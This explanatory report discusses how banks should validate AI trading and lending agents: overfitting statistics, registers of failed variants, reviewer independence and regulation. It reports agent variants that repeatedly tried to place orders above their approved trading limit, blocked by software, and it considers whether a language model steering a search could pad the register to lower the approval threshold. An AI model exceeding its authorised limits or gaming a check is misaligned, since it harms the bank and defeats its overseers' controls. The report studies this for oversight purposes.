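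Hiding variants distorts the estimate. Adding variants only to lose also distorts it, because they push the winner up the ranking. In a guided search, where each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones, Bailey and colleagues would include only the final version. If the desk worked this way, it may have far fewer than 200 usable columns, even though all 200 attempts count for deflation. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the estimate as a search target, since a search designed to minimize it will overfit to it.

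### What happened to strategies found by language models

In a preprint from August 2026, Gencay applied both methods to language models that searched for strategies. One set of tests covered 453 large US stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021 for the search and from 2022 to 2025 for the check. At any time, a strategy could trade only the 200 stocks with the highest recent trading volume. The other set covered 39 exchange-traded funds in shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin, using data from 2007 to 2016 for the search and from 2017 to 2025 for the check.

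OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each proposed 100 strategies for the stocks, of which 99 and 80, respectively, were valid. Gencay also ran five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 and a search on the funds. He counted every evaluation when calculating the deflation.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in the search period | Sharpe ratio afterwards | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Probability of overfitting |
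|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks: best from GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 86% | 1% |
| Stocks: best from Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 18% | 51% |
| Stocks: five shorter searches | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 15% to 29% | – |
| Funds: best from the language model | 0.37 | −0.23 | – | 80% |
| Funds: equal amounts of all 39 | 0.33 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Funds: S&P 500 fund alone | 0.42 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Stocks: planted leak | 34.7 | 51.5 | 100% | – |

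None of the language models' strategies passed. The first row, from the search described earlier, closely resembles the example agent. Its strategy was the best of 102 recorded trials over five years, and luck alone would have produced a ratio of about 1.21. The probability of overfitting was only 1% because the strategy also ranked high among the others on data not used to select it. But most of the others lost money, so a high rank was weak evidence that the strategy was good. For the funds, by contrast, the 80% probability was calculated from the search period alone and was a correct warning before Gencay looked at the later data. A reviewer should want to see both the ratio expected from luck and the probability of overfitting.

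The five shorter searches are the best evidence against rejecting strategies for low deflated ratios. In the later period, all five strategies made a profit of 26% to 33% over four years, which a desk that rejected them would have missed. But that profit reflected little skill, since holding the same stocks in equal amounts earned 41% at a similar Sharpe ratio.

Two of the benchmarks in the table passed Gencay's final standard, which requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the later Sharpe ratio to lie above zero. They were the equal mix of 39 funds (0.07 to 1.46) and the S&P 500 fund (0.24 to 1.53). The standard therefore does not reject everything. However, these benchmarks had nine years of later data, while the stock strategies had only four, too few for a moderate ratio to pass.

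The planted leak gave a strategy each stock's return for the next day. Gencay reports that the strategy passed both selection tests. Deflation checks whether a score is too high to be luck, and a ratio of 35 obviously is. Splitting the history doesn't expose the leak either, because a strategy that has the next day's returns wins on every block. The desk has to remove leaks from the data before it runs either test.

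In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gencay (2026) had the software compare each candidate with the luck threshold during the search. Of 37 searches run this way, 36 ended without approving a strategy, while all 16 searches without the threshold reported one. In both groups, every confidence interval for later performance included zero. A search with 100 candidates cost about $2 with GPT-4.1 or $7 with Claude Sonnet 5, so cost no longer limits how many variants a desk can try.

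Both works are preprints by one independent researcher, and nobody else appears to have replicated them. The stock strategies used price and volume data in the main tests, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. A newer model with better data might find something real, but the threshold would be the same for the same number of attempts.

### How bank strategies did after launch

*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared the backtests and live results of 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted to clients. The strategies covered five asset classes, and the median fall in the Sharpe ratio after launch was 73%. According to LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. A 73% fall would take the example agent's Sharpe ratio from 1.6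 to about 0.4.

Selection bias probably does not explain the whole fall. The live period, 2005 to 2015, included a financial crisis, and the backtests may have understated trading costs. But the sample may also understate the fall. According to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), Suhonen and colleagues chose the 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000 because these had enough data. This could have excluded some that banks withdrew early. In Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, Lennkh says that withdrawn strategies appear to have deteriorated more than the rest. Two in five strategies in his later data had been withdrawn.

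*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compares backtests with later performance for a large cohort of individual algorithms rather than bank products.

### Are 200 variants really 200 attempts?

The formula exaggerates the role of luck when many of the variants are near-copies. If 180 of them differed from another variant only in a comma or a rounding rule, the desk made about 20 real attempts. Correcting the count can change the verdict. The example agent scores 93% and narrowly fails with 20 independent variants, but scores 97% and passes with eight. A count that low is possible, since Gencay's follow-up puts its hundred-candidate searches at anywhere from 6 to 32 independent variants, depending on the measure.

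A lower count is right for clusters of near-copies, but not for variants that resemble each other because they all hold the same 12 funds. A good year for those funds lifts every ratio together, so the spread between the variants reflects only their differences, and the formula already uses that spread. In the simplest case, where every pair is equally correlated, the formula correctly predicts how far the best will lie above the average when it uses the full count of 200.

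Near-copies can also make the threshold too low. Suppose the desk added 200 variants whose ratios all equalled the average of the first 200. The count would double, but the spread would shrink from 0.5 to 0.35, so the threshold would fall from 1.38 to 1.05. The agent's score would rise from 69% to 89%, though the agent had not changed. With 600 of these added variants, the score would reach 96% and the agent would pass.

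Gencay calls this variance dilution and proposes two defences. The desk could fix a minimum spread before the search starts, or it could keep the threshold from falling once it has risen. He also counts every variant during the search, because adjusting the count for similarity would reward near-copies a second time.

The example desk agreed in January to count every variant. Using a lower count in December would change the pass mark, which under the desk's own rules requires fresh test data. For its next agent, the desk could agree on a method for grouping near-copies before it starts.

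### Does a good economic reason lower the bar?

Some researchers would trust a strategy with a sound economic explanation more than one that a computer found by trial and error, and they have a point. If a pass multiplies the odds of skill by 16, as in the earlier example of a pass mark set in advance, an idea with a 1% chance of being right ends up at 14%, and one with a 20% chance ends up at 80%. Gencay makes a related argument for hypotheses stated before the test. With a single variant, the threshold is zero and there is no penalty for searching.

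All 200 of the example desk's variants rest on the same reason. "Bonds lose value when inflation news worsens" may justify building an agent that reads the news, but it doesn't explain why the 143rd prompt should beat the 142nd. The reason can raise a reviewer's confidence in the whole group, but the desk still has to correct for the luck involved in picking the best of 200 results.

An idea can also come from earlier testing that the desk can't see. Published strategies became well known partly because they had worked on past data, and a language model was trained on text about many of them. If the model proposes one in its first reply, the desk has run one test, but other people may have run thousands on the same historical data.

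A single hypothesis can also be wrong. Gencay tested his own set of weekly trading rules on a gold fund. As the only variant, it scored 85% for 2007 to 2016. From 2017 to 2025 it lost 13%, while holding gold gained 257%.

### Does a clean holdout make the count unnecessary?

The best objection to this arithmetic is that the desk could skip it by freezing one agent and testing it once on data that played no part in the choice. Luck from the search cannot carry over to that test, so a worthless agent has a 5% chance of passing at the 5% significance level, whether it was the best of two variants or of two million.

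Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of holdouts because a researcher may already have used the data or may know what happened in that period. They add that holding back enough data for a firm conclusion leaves less for development, while a short holdout can easily mislead. They also object that the method ignores the number of trials. This last criticism seems too strong for a holdout that the desk really opens only once, because ignoring the search makes its result easy to interpret. Their other criticisms are harder to answer. Campbell Harvey, a finance researcher quoted by The Economist (2015), goes further and says that the only true test is whether the strategy works in future.

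The example desk's eleven-month holdout is too short to separate skill from luck, so the reviewer will have to rely mostly on the five-year backtest, and needs the count of variants to interpret it. The case for relying on the holdout alone would be much stronger for a lending agent with thousands of recent loans in its holdout.

Selection can also return at the holdout stage. Zhang allows at most three finalists into his second stage and divides the 5% error allowance equally among them. A bank needs a similar correction across its desks. If 20 desks each test one worthless agent on a clean holdout at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Each desk could truthfully say that it had tested one agent once, and only someone who counted the holdout tests across the whole bank would see the problem.

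## Keeping a complete record of failed variants

A reviewer can calculate four of the deflated Sharpe ratio's six inputs from the agent's returns: the Sharpe ratio, the number of days, the skew and the kurtosis. The other two, the number of independent variants and the spread of their Sharpe ratios, depend on variants that the desk dropped. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, observe that researchers commonly hide, fail to track or under-report these two numbers, for reasons that range from negligence to fraud. They add that without these numbers, nobody can assess whether a discovery is false.

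Published results do not make up for a missing record of failed variants. Some recent studies of reported test statistics conclude that most published investment factors are real. According to LeCompte, in *False Discovery Iceberg in Finance Research?*, López de Prado and Fabozzi argue that such statistics cannot show the share of false discoveries if researchers picked them from the results of an unreported search.

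In *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019), López de Prado reports the results discarded while developing a real investment strategy and uses them to estimate the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio. A bank can do the same with its register of variants.

### What an entry contains

The entry below is for variant 143, which the example desk dropped in June. The developers use a coding agent, a separate AI system, to write and test new versions of the prompt.

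| Field | Entry for variant 143 |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 143, opened on 9 June 2026 at 14:12, before the run began |
| Author | The coding agent, on a named developer's instructions (attached) |
| Starting point | Variant 131 |
| Change | Adds the sentence "Try to recover any shortfall against the target by Friday" |
| Expected effect | Higher returns after a bad start to the week |
| Settings | Hash of the full configuration record |
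| Data window | January 2021 to December 2025, 1,250 trading days, with a hash of the dataset |
| Results | Sharpe ratio of 1.4 after costs, with a file of all 1,250 daily returns and the raw replies |
| Limit breaches | On 37 days, orders above the $5 million daily limit without approval, all blocked by the software |
| Decision | Dropped on 10 June by the developer |
| Reason | Limit breaches, not performance |

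For a lending agent, the results field would hold the decision on each application and the later repayment record.

The software should open the entry before it starts the run. If it waited for a final result, it would not record a run that a developer stopped after two bad years, even though the developer had learned something from it.

The desk also needs a rule for what counts as a new variant. Fifty runs of one configuration are one variant with fifty results. A change to the prompt, the length of the data window or the way replies are turned into orders creates a new variant if the desk was free to keep whichever version did best.

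Variants that the desk dropped for misconduct belong in the register because they show where the design fails. Suppose the instructions for 40 of the 200 variants included a sentence about catching up with a target, and eight of those 40 repeatedly tried to exceed the limits, compared with one of the other 160. The final agent's instructions don't include such a sentence, but a manager might want to add one after a poor quarter and could see from the register why that is a bad idea.

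These variants also count towards the 200 if they had a backtest, because the desk would have presented one of them if it had behaved well and scored highest.

### Why the register needs every return series

If a desk has tried 200 variants, a reviewer needs their daily returns as well as their Sharpe ratios to work out how many were really separate attempts. Two variants that both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 may hold nearly the same portfolio every day, or they may have made their money in different years.

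López de Prado and Lewis use those returns to sort variants into groups:

1. Calculate the correlation between the returns of every pair of variants.
2. Turn each correlation into a distance, √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2), which is 0 for identical returns and 1 for exactly opposite ones.
3. Compare each variant's distances to all the others, so that two variants count as close if they relate to the rest in the same way.
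4. Try different numbers of groups and keep the grouping in which variants lie closest to their own group and furthest from the next one. Regroup any clusters that fit poorly.
5. Combine each group into a single return series and calculate its Sharpe ratio.

The deflation formula uses the number of groups instead of the number of variants, and the spread between the groups' Sharpe ratios instead of the spread between the variants' ratios. López de Prado and Lewis tested the grouping method on simulated sets of 20 to 160 return series with a known number of groups. The method frequently found the right number, with some outliers. However, they built those groups to be distinct, and real variants are harder to separate. The example desk's variants all hold the same 12 funds, so their returns would all look alike. The desk should first subtract the drift rule's daily return from each variant's,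 so that the correlations reflect the variants' own decisions.

Suppose the 200 variants amount to 15 independent groups and the spread stays at 0.5. The best ratio expected from luck falls from 1.38 to 0.89, and the example agent's deflated Sharpe ratio rises from 69% to about 94%, just short of the 95% mark. The spread matters as much as the count. With 15 groups, a spread of 0.6 gives 88% and a spread of 0.4 gives 98%. A desk that kept only its variants' Sharpe ratios would have to guess the spread between groups.

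A simpler measure, the Kish effective size, uses only the average correlation between variants:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)

At an average correlation of 0.06, 200 variants count as about 15 independent ones, and at 0.5 they count as only two. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the desk first removed the funds' shared movements.

The method used to count variants can easily decide the verdict. In his follow-up work, Gençay measured searches of about a hundred candidates each. The Kish measure gave 10 to 32 independent candidates, an estimate of how many separate patterns the returns contain gave 6 to 8, and a count of distinct hypotheses, based on how the candidates were specified, gave 22 to 44. The example agent passes with 13 variants and fails with 14, so a desk that chose its method after seeing the counts could probably get the verdict it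 wanted.

### When extra entries lower the threshold

A developer can distort the register by adding entries as well as by hiding them. As the last section showed, near-copies reduce the spread of Sharpe ratios and so lower the threshold. Gençay works out when this happens. Suppose the register holds 100 variants and the desk adds one whose Sharpe ratio equals their average. The spread falls by about 0.5%, while the larger count raises the luck factor by only about 0.1%. The threshold therefore falls by roughly 0.4%, which makes the current favourite slightly easier to approve.

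He tested the effect by adding 30 near-average copies to each of 12 recorded searches. The ordinary threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. It fell by 0.05 when he applied a minimum spread of about 0.35, which he had set from earlier searches, and a threshold that was not allowed to fall stayed the same.

Both defences have a drawback. A minimum spread limits how far the threshold can fall but does not stop it from falling. A threshold that can never fall gives the searcher a reason to avoid unusual candidates, since one extreme score could raise it for good. The grouping method also gives some protection, because 200 copies of one variant form a single group and hardly affect the spread between groups. It would not help against many mediocre variants with unrelated returns.

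A language model could in principle learn to pad the register by itself. Gençay compared searches in which the model steering the search saw the current threshold with searches in which it saw only the raw scores. The share of candidates that were near-copies of earlier ones was 69% when the model saw the current threshold, 65% when it saw only the raw scores, and 64% when it saw a threshold that could not fall. One would expect this pattern if the model exploited the weakness, but with such small differences and only three searches per setting, it could easily be chance.

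Of his 53 searches, 37 applied the threshold, and 36 of those found nothing to approve. The one approved strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54. A bank's register must therefore be able to record a search that found nothing. If the software creates an entry only when a strategy is approved, most honestly conducted searches will be missing.

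### Three ways to make the register complete

The easiest method is to ask the developers to declare what they tried. Only they know about informal trials, such as a quick look at a chart or an idea that failed at a previous employer. But they forget some trials and have an incentive to report few, and a reviewer who has only their declaration cannot check it.

With automatic logging, nobody has to remember to record each run. The bank keeps the test data on one server, lets nobody run a backtest anywhere else, and has the server log every run. Zhang built a research system of this kind in *Hard to Fool*. The system records every proposal, refusal, crash and result, and each record includes a hash of the one before it, so a later change to any record breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the start without being detected, unless the latest hash is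 sent to the independent reviewer every day.

Logging at a single point can still undercount trials. If developers may submit any program, a single program could try 1,000 settings internally and return the best, and the server would log one run. Zhang's system avoids this by accepting only a short description of a trading rule in a fixed format, which trusted software then evaluates. Proposals in the wrong format go into the log but don't count as trials.

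Zhang also rejects near-copies before testing them and allows at most two candidates from the same family of ideas, so that a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas. Leaving untested near-copies out of the count is fair because nobody has seen their results. But the software judges similarity before any returns exist, so it may miss rules that are described differently but make almost the same trades. Gençay rejects only exact copies and tests the rest, which wastes more trials but keeps the returns for anyone who wants to group the variants later.

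Zhang's table of results covers about two dozen campaigns, most of them failures. In one, none of the 120 rules tested for managing an open options position did better than holding it. In another, only one of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market, passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was predicting. Zhang now guards against this leak. The options rule that later collapsed on its holdout came from the language model's thirteenth run, so a count that began with that run would have missed the previous twelve. The table lists every campaign recorded in Zhang's files, but an outsider cannot know whether there were others.

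The biggest gap in automatic logging is work done outside the logged system. Daily prices of exchange-traded funds are public, so a developer can run a backtest on a laptop at home.

Reconciliation means comparing the register with bills and access logs to find work missing from the register. The example agent calls the vendor's language model once per simulated day, so one backtest takes 1,250 calls and 200 variants take 250,000. If the vendor billed the desk for 400,000 calls, the other 150,000 would be enough for 120 more backtests. Some of those calls may come from behaviour tests or repeated runs, but the desk should be able to match them to entries in the register.

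This check works well for the example agent because each of its backtests needs many calls. It is much weaker when a language model only proposes rules and ordinary software tests them. Gençay compared his records with about $160 of provider bills. Software had logged about $102 of this, and he estimated the rest from the average cost of a run because his control searches ran on an older version that did not record usage. A search with the cheaper model cost only about 1% of the total bill, so one undeclared search would be too small to detect this way.

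Bills also don't show trials that reuse old replies. If the desk stores the agent's raw replies and then tries ten rules for turning them into orders, it has created ten variants without making any new calls. Trials run on personal accounts don't appear on the desk's bills either.

The desk should record variants through the logging server by default, reconcile its entries with the bills every month, and use declarations for any that neither method captures. It can also report how many variants would change the verdict. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 2.3, tested on the same five years with a spread of 0.5, would pass with up to about 600 variants. If the register showed 200, a few dozen forgotten trials would not change the verdict, but a single one would fail an agent that had 13 registered variants and could pass with no more than 13.

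### Trials that the vendor ran

None of these methods covers trials run outside the bank. The vendor may have trained and compared many versions of its language model before releasing one, and it rarely says how many.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how undisclosed trials affected Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Their data covered January 2024 to April 2025. A few providers could test several private variants at once and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. In a simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points.

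Part of such a gain can be real, because some variants are better than others. But if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still, on average, have been about two standard errors above their true level. The researchers also found no guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the ranking permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many of these variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that it showed users one of their own models less often than rival models. Their interest doesn't change the arithmetic of picking the best score, but it is a reason to seek independent confirmation of their other findings.

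Whether a bank should add a vendor's trials to its own count depends on what the vendor selected for, because selection inflates the score used to select. If the vendor picked its model for pleasant conversation, that choice did not inflate the example agent's returns, although the bank should discount the model's place in the ranking. If the vendor sells a finished trading agent that it tuned on prices from 2021 to 2025, the agent's failed versions matter as much as the desk's own, and the bank should ask for their number and return series in the contract. If the vendor refuses, the bank has to rely on data from after the vendor finished tuning.

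### What the rules require

SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and other agencies, does not mention rejected versions. The inventory it describes covers models "under development or in use", which excludes dropped variants. Its passage on documentation covers recommendations, responses and exceptions, but not the number of attempts before the final model.

The agencies come closer in two other passages, where they mention comparing alternative assumptions and methods as a form of testing and expect validators to evaluate "both the quality and extent of developmental evidence". A reviewer could reasonably ask for the failed versions on that basis. But the guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes agents.

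The Reserve Bank of India decided against uniform documentation standards and left the matter to each firm's board. The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems, including test logs and signed test reports, but it does not expressly require a count of rejected versions. For now, a bank has to set its own requirement to keep a complete register. The example desk did so when it set a pass mark that accounts for every variant, because it can't calculate the result without a complete register.

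### Less discriminatory alternatives in lending

A lender can also use the register to look for less discriminatory alternatives to its lending agent. These are versions that serve the lender's purpose about as well but have a less unequal effect on groups the law protects, such as those defined by race or sex.

Suppose a bank tried 60 variants of a lending agent. The one it chose approves 70% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, and 3.0% of its borrowers default. A variant it rejected approves 69% and 60%, and 3.1% of its borrowers default. On a test with 6,000 loans, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in defaults is well within random error. The bank therefore has little evidence that the chosen agent lends more safely than the rejected one, but clear evidence that it refuses more people from the second group, which nobody would notice if the register contained only default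 rates.

Luck affects this search too, so the variant with the smallest gap between groups, out of 60, will often look a little fairer than it is. The bank should check it on applications that were not used to choose it. Over a thousand applicants, a reduction of ten percentage points in the gap is unlikely to be mostly luck, but a reduction of one point may be.

US law on this is changing. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others and the lender could reasonably have met its business need in a less harmful way. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long described such an "effects test". In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

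Federal policy has turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. Whether the test still applies depends on the rulemaking and any court challenge, so the bank's lawyers should put a dated opinion in the file. State laws may also apply. A lender that stops looking for less discriminatory alternatives because federal agencies have lost interest is relying on courts, states and the next administration to agree. That seems unwise, because the search adds little work when the bank is already testing dozens of variants.

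### Four objections to keeping the register

Cost is the weakest objection to keeping a complete record. The return series of 200 variants contain 250,000 numbers, which fit in a few megabytes. Raw replies take more space, but storing them costs little compared with generating them. The main expense is staff time, about 17 hours for 200 variants if a developer spends five minutes recording the reasons for each. Although one person would notice that burden, it is small for a project that will control $50 million.

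Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A competitor who saw the register would learn what works and what is not worth trying. Access controls can deal with this inside the bank. An outside reviewer who only needs to recalculate the deflated Sharpe ratio can work with numbered return series, without the prompts. Someone with the daily returns and the public prices of 12 funds could still estimate roughly what each variant held. The reviewer also couldn't judge misconduct without seeing the settings.

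Lawyers may object that the register gives the other side evidence in a lawsuit. If the example agent later broke its limits, a claimant could use variant 143 to argue that the bank had known about the danger. In the lending example, the bank would find it hard to explain in court why it had not used the fairer variant. The lawyers would be right that the register makes a badly reasoned decision easier to prove. Some banks direct searches for fairer variants through their lawyers to keep them confidential, but a bank that wants to cite a search in its defence will usually have to disclose it.

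Keeping no register is also risky. Computing logs, emails and developers' memories would still show that the bank tried other versions, but not why it dropped them. Deleting records once a lawsuit is expected can bring separate penalties. The sensible course is to record reasons the bank would be willing to defend and to set the retention period before any dispute arises.

The remaining worry is that recording every failure will make researchers timid, because each one raises the threshold for the next success. The statistical penalty is small. For the example desk, the 201st variant would raise the threshold by less than 0.001, and going from 200 variants to 2,000 would raise it by about 0.34. How managers react matters more. If they treat a long list of failures as a sign of poor work, developers will move their experiments to places where nobody logs them.

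A strict threshold can also reject good strategies. In a small exploratory set of searches by Gençay, which used company accounts as well as prices, the software rejected strategies that later reached Sharpe ratios of up to 0.77. Their confidence intervals included zero, so the results may have been luck. His tests included no strategy with a known advantage, so nobody knows how often his threshold would reject one. A bank that adopts such a threshold could measure this by adding a small artificial profit to a simulated market and counting how often the search finds it.

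## Who can review the file and what the reviewer does

The example desk wrote the purpose statement, ran the tests and kept the register, and it also wants the agent to launch, so someone without that interest has to check the work. The check counts as effective challenge only if the reviewer meets the Federal Reserve's three conditions of expertise, independence and standing.

### Expertise, independence and standing

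Reviewing the example agent takes knowledge of statistics, language models and fund trading. Few people have all three, so the bank will probably need a small team. The bank can test the team's expertise by planting ten errors in an old file and counting how many the team finds.

Independence is harder to measure. The bank has to ask what each reviewer would gain or lose from an approval, including money, promotion, friendships and pride in earlier advice.

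Past reviews show whether a review team has enough standing to get models changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) suggests looking for actual cases in which a review led to a change in a model. If a quarter of the models that desks submit need a change, the chance that 20 reviews in a row would rightly ask for none is about 0.3%. A team with that record either misses faults or can't get anyone to fix them.

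### Four doubtful candidates

A reviewer whose bonus comes out of the desk's profits is not independent, however honest he is. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. This reviewer would probably search harder for an error that understated the agent's returns than for a leak that inflated them. Paying his bonus from the risk department's budget removes most of the problem. The agencies also suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. This needs care, because a bonus for each fault found would lead reviewers to report many trivial ones.

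It is harder to decide whether a skilled colleague who advised on the design can review the file. She may have no money at stake, but if she recommended the news summaries, a finding that they are useless would count against her judgment. A colleague who once answered a factual question about settlement dates has no such conflict. In a bank where only two people understand language models, the loss of expertise from excluding the adviser could outweigh the gain in independence. The 2011 guidance allows developers to do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviews it critically and does further work. On the same principle, the adviser could run tests and explain the design, while someone else chose the tests, graded the findings and signed the opinion.

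An outside firm may have the expertise, but if the desk chose it, the firm has a reason to please the desk to win the next contract. The desk could also consult several firms and file only the most favorable report. If each of three firms independently has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that at least one misses it is 49%. The risk department should therefore choose and pay the firm, and receive its drafts. The firm also needs an ally inside the bank, because an outsider has little power to get anything changed. In 2011, the agencies called for a written scope of work and a named employee who could understand and evaluate the results.

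The vendor knows its language model better than anyone else but has an interest in declaring it sound. Even an honest certificate would provide little information about the example agent, because the vendor has not tested the desk's prompt, tools and limits. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted vendors to supply test results and state known limitations, but expected banks to validate their own use of the product. The vendor's certificate belongs in the file as evidence for the reviewer to weigh.

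### Independence in the 2011 and 2026 guidance

Under the 2011 interagency guidance, people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in the outcome. SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and other agencies issued to replace that guidance, states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

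The two texts are closer than these passages suggest. The Federal Reserve's 2011 covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), asked only for "a degree of independence". The guidance attached to it described independence as "not an end in itself" and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. SR 26-2 still asks for sufficient independence and gives misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest. But it omits the earlier guidance's general rule against reviewers with a stake in the outcome, its advice on reviewers' pay and its requirement that an independent party check validation work done by developers.

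There is a good case for the newer wording. Staff in a separate department can end up just completing checklists for models they don't understand, while a nearby colleague might find the error in an afternoon. Small banks may not be able to afford a separate team.

The case for the older wording is that rigour is hard to see from outside. Senior managers can quickly check whom a reviewer reports to and who pays her, but to find out whether she was rigorous they would have to repeat part of her work. A conflict of interest also tends to make a reviewer less rigorous in small ways, such as skipping a test or leaving a doubt out of the report. For an agent that moves money by itself, the bank should require separation first and then judge the review by its rigour. SR 26-2 doesn't cover such agents, so its more relaxed wording is no particular reason to relax the separation requirement for them.

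### A trial with environmental auditors

The best evidence that a reviewer's incentives change the findings comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and regular recertification, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

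For about half the plants, the researchers changed the system by assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a type of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions.

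Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another, since a plant that can still choose its auditor will favour a lenient one even if someone repeats the measurements. The package also didn't end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

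The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. The results seem to apply fairly well to an outside firm that the desk hires, because the firm has the same reason to be lenient. They are less informative about a salaried reviewer who doesn't depend on the desk for work. A second team can also measure pollution to find the correct reading, whereas competent reviewers may disagree about whether a design is sound.

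Some findings in a model review are measurements, such as a Sharpe ratio or a count of limit breaches. A second reviewer could repeat a random 20% of these, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If the first reviewer had misreported five measurements, the second would have about a 67% chance of catching at least one.

### The standing of risk officers

The evidence for standing is weaker. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index from six facts, such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks had a chief risk officer in 81% of the yearly observations, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21%.

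Tail risk here is the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days each year, and it averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had a tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower in the following year, depending on the method. For an average bank, that means a loss of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

A cautious bank might both promote its risk officer and take fewer risks, without one causing the other. The link between the two held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences in culture as the explanation. But a bank could still become more cautious and change both at once. They consider it very difficult to separate these explanations, though their further tests suggest that changes in caution can't account for the whole link.

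The study covers the standing of top executives and boards, who are several levels above the person who reruns a backtest. It makes it more plausible that a model reviewer's standing matters, but doesn't show how much the reviewer's rank would change a review. The bank can still easily have the reviewer report to the chief risk officer, so that a dispute with the desk reaches someone of at least equal rank.

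### Rebuilding the agent and repeating the tests

The reviewer starts with an empty computer and the file, and tries to rebuild the agent without help. She writes down every question she has to ask the developers, because each one marks a gap in the file. She then runs the stored replies of all 200 variants through the test software and compares the resulting Sharpe ratios with those in the register.

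Next she draws 20 variants at random and runs them again, which takes 25,000 calls. She should leave the winning variant out of the draw, because selection bias has probably inflated its registered score. If the desk registered a single, unselected run of each variant, the new run should score lower only about half the time. By chance, it would score lower for 16 or more of the 20 only about 0.6% of the time. If that happens, the desk may have run each variant several times and registered the best run, or the vendor may have changed the model.

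The developers know all the tests in the file and may have adjusted the prompt until the agent passed them, so the reviewer writes some of her own. In one, a fund splits its shares two for one, so the price halves overnight while the number of shares doubles. In another, the market closes early. Suppose the agent handles 58 of 60 cases from the file correctly but only 45 of the reviewer's 60 new ones. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 500.

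The new cases might simply be harder. To find out, the reviewer can give both sets to a variant from the register that the desk built before it started fixing failures. If that variant does about equally well on both, the desk has probably fitted the final agent to the familiar tests. Like a holdout, the new cases work only once, so the next review needs fresh ones.

### Opening the holdout and recounting the variants

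The ideal holdout is data that the developers never had. In lending, the bank's data team can set aside a tenth of the loan records for the reviewer before giving the developers the rest. Fund prices are public, so the reviewer in the example has to settle for the 11 months of 2026 that the desk kept back.

Suppose she opens this holdout and the agent's yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.7. That is within one standard error of both zero and the backtest's 1.6, so she can report only that she found no sign of a large fault.

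The reviewer also checks the number of variants. Suppose the logs show that the desk tried 12 rules for turning replies into orders and never registered them. Adding them to the 200 registered variants, with the same spread across variants, lowers the agent's deflated Sharpe ratio from 69% to 68%. The verdict stays the same, but the omission still deserves a finding because it could have changed the verdict in a closer case.

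### Grading the findings and writing the opinion

Grades tell the bank which faults it must fix first. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires institutions to aim to resolve all model defects of high and medium severity and to keep the number of minor ones low. An institution that decides to leave a defect in place must assess the risk and report it to senior management and the board. The example reviewer's findings might look like this:

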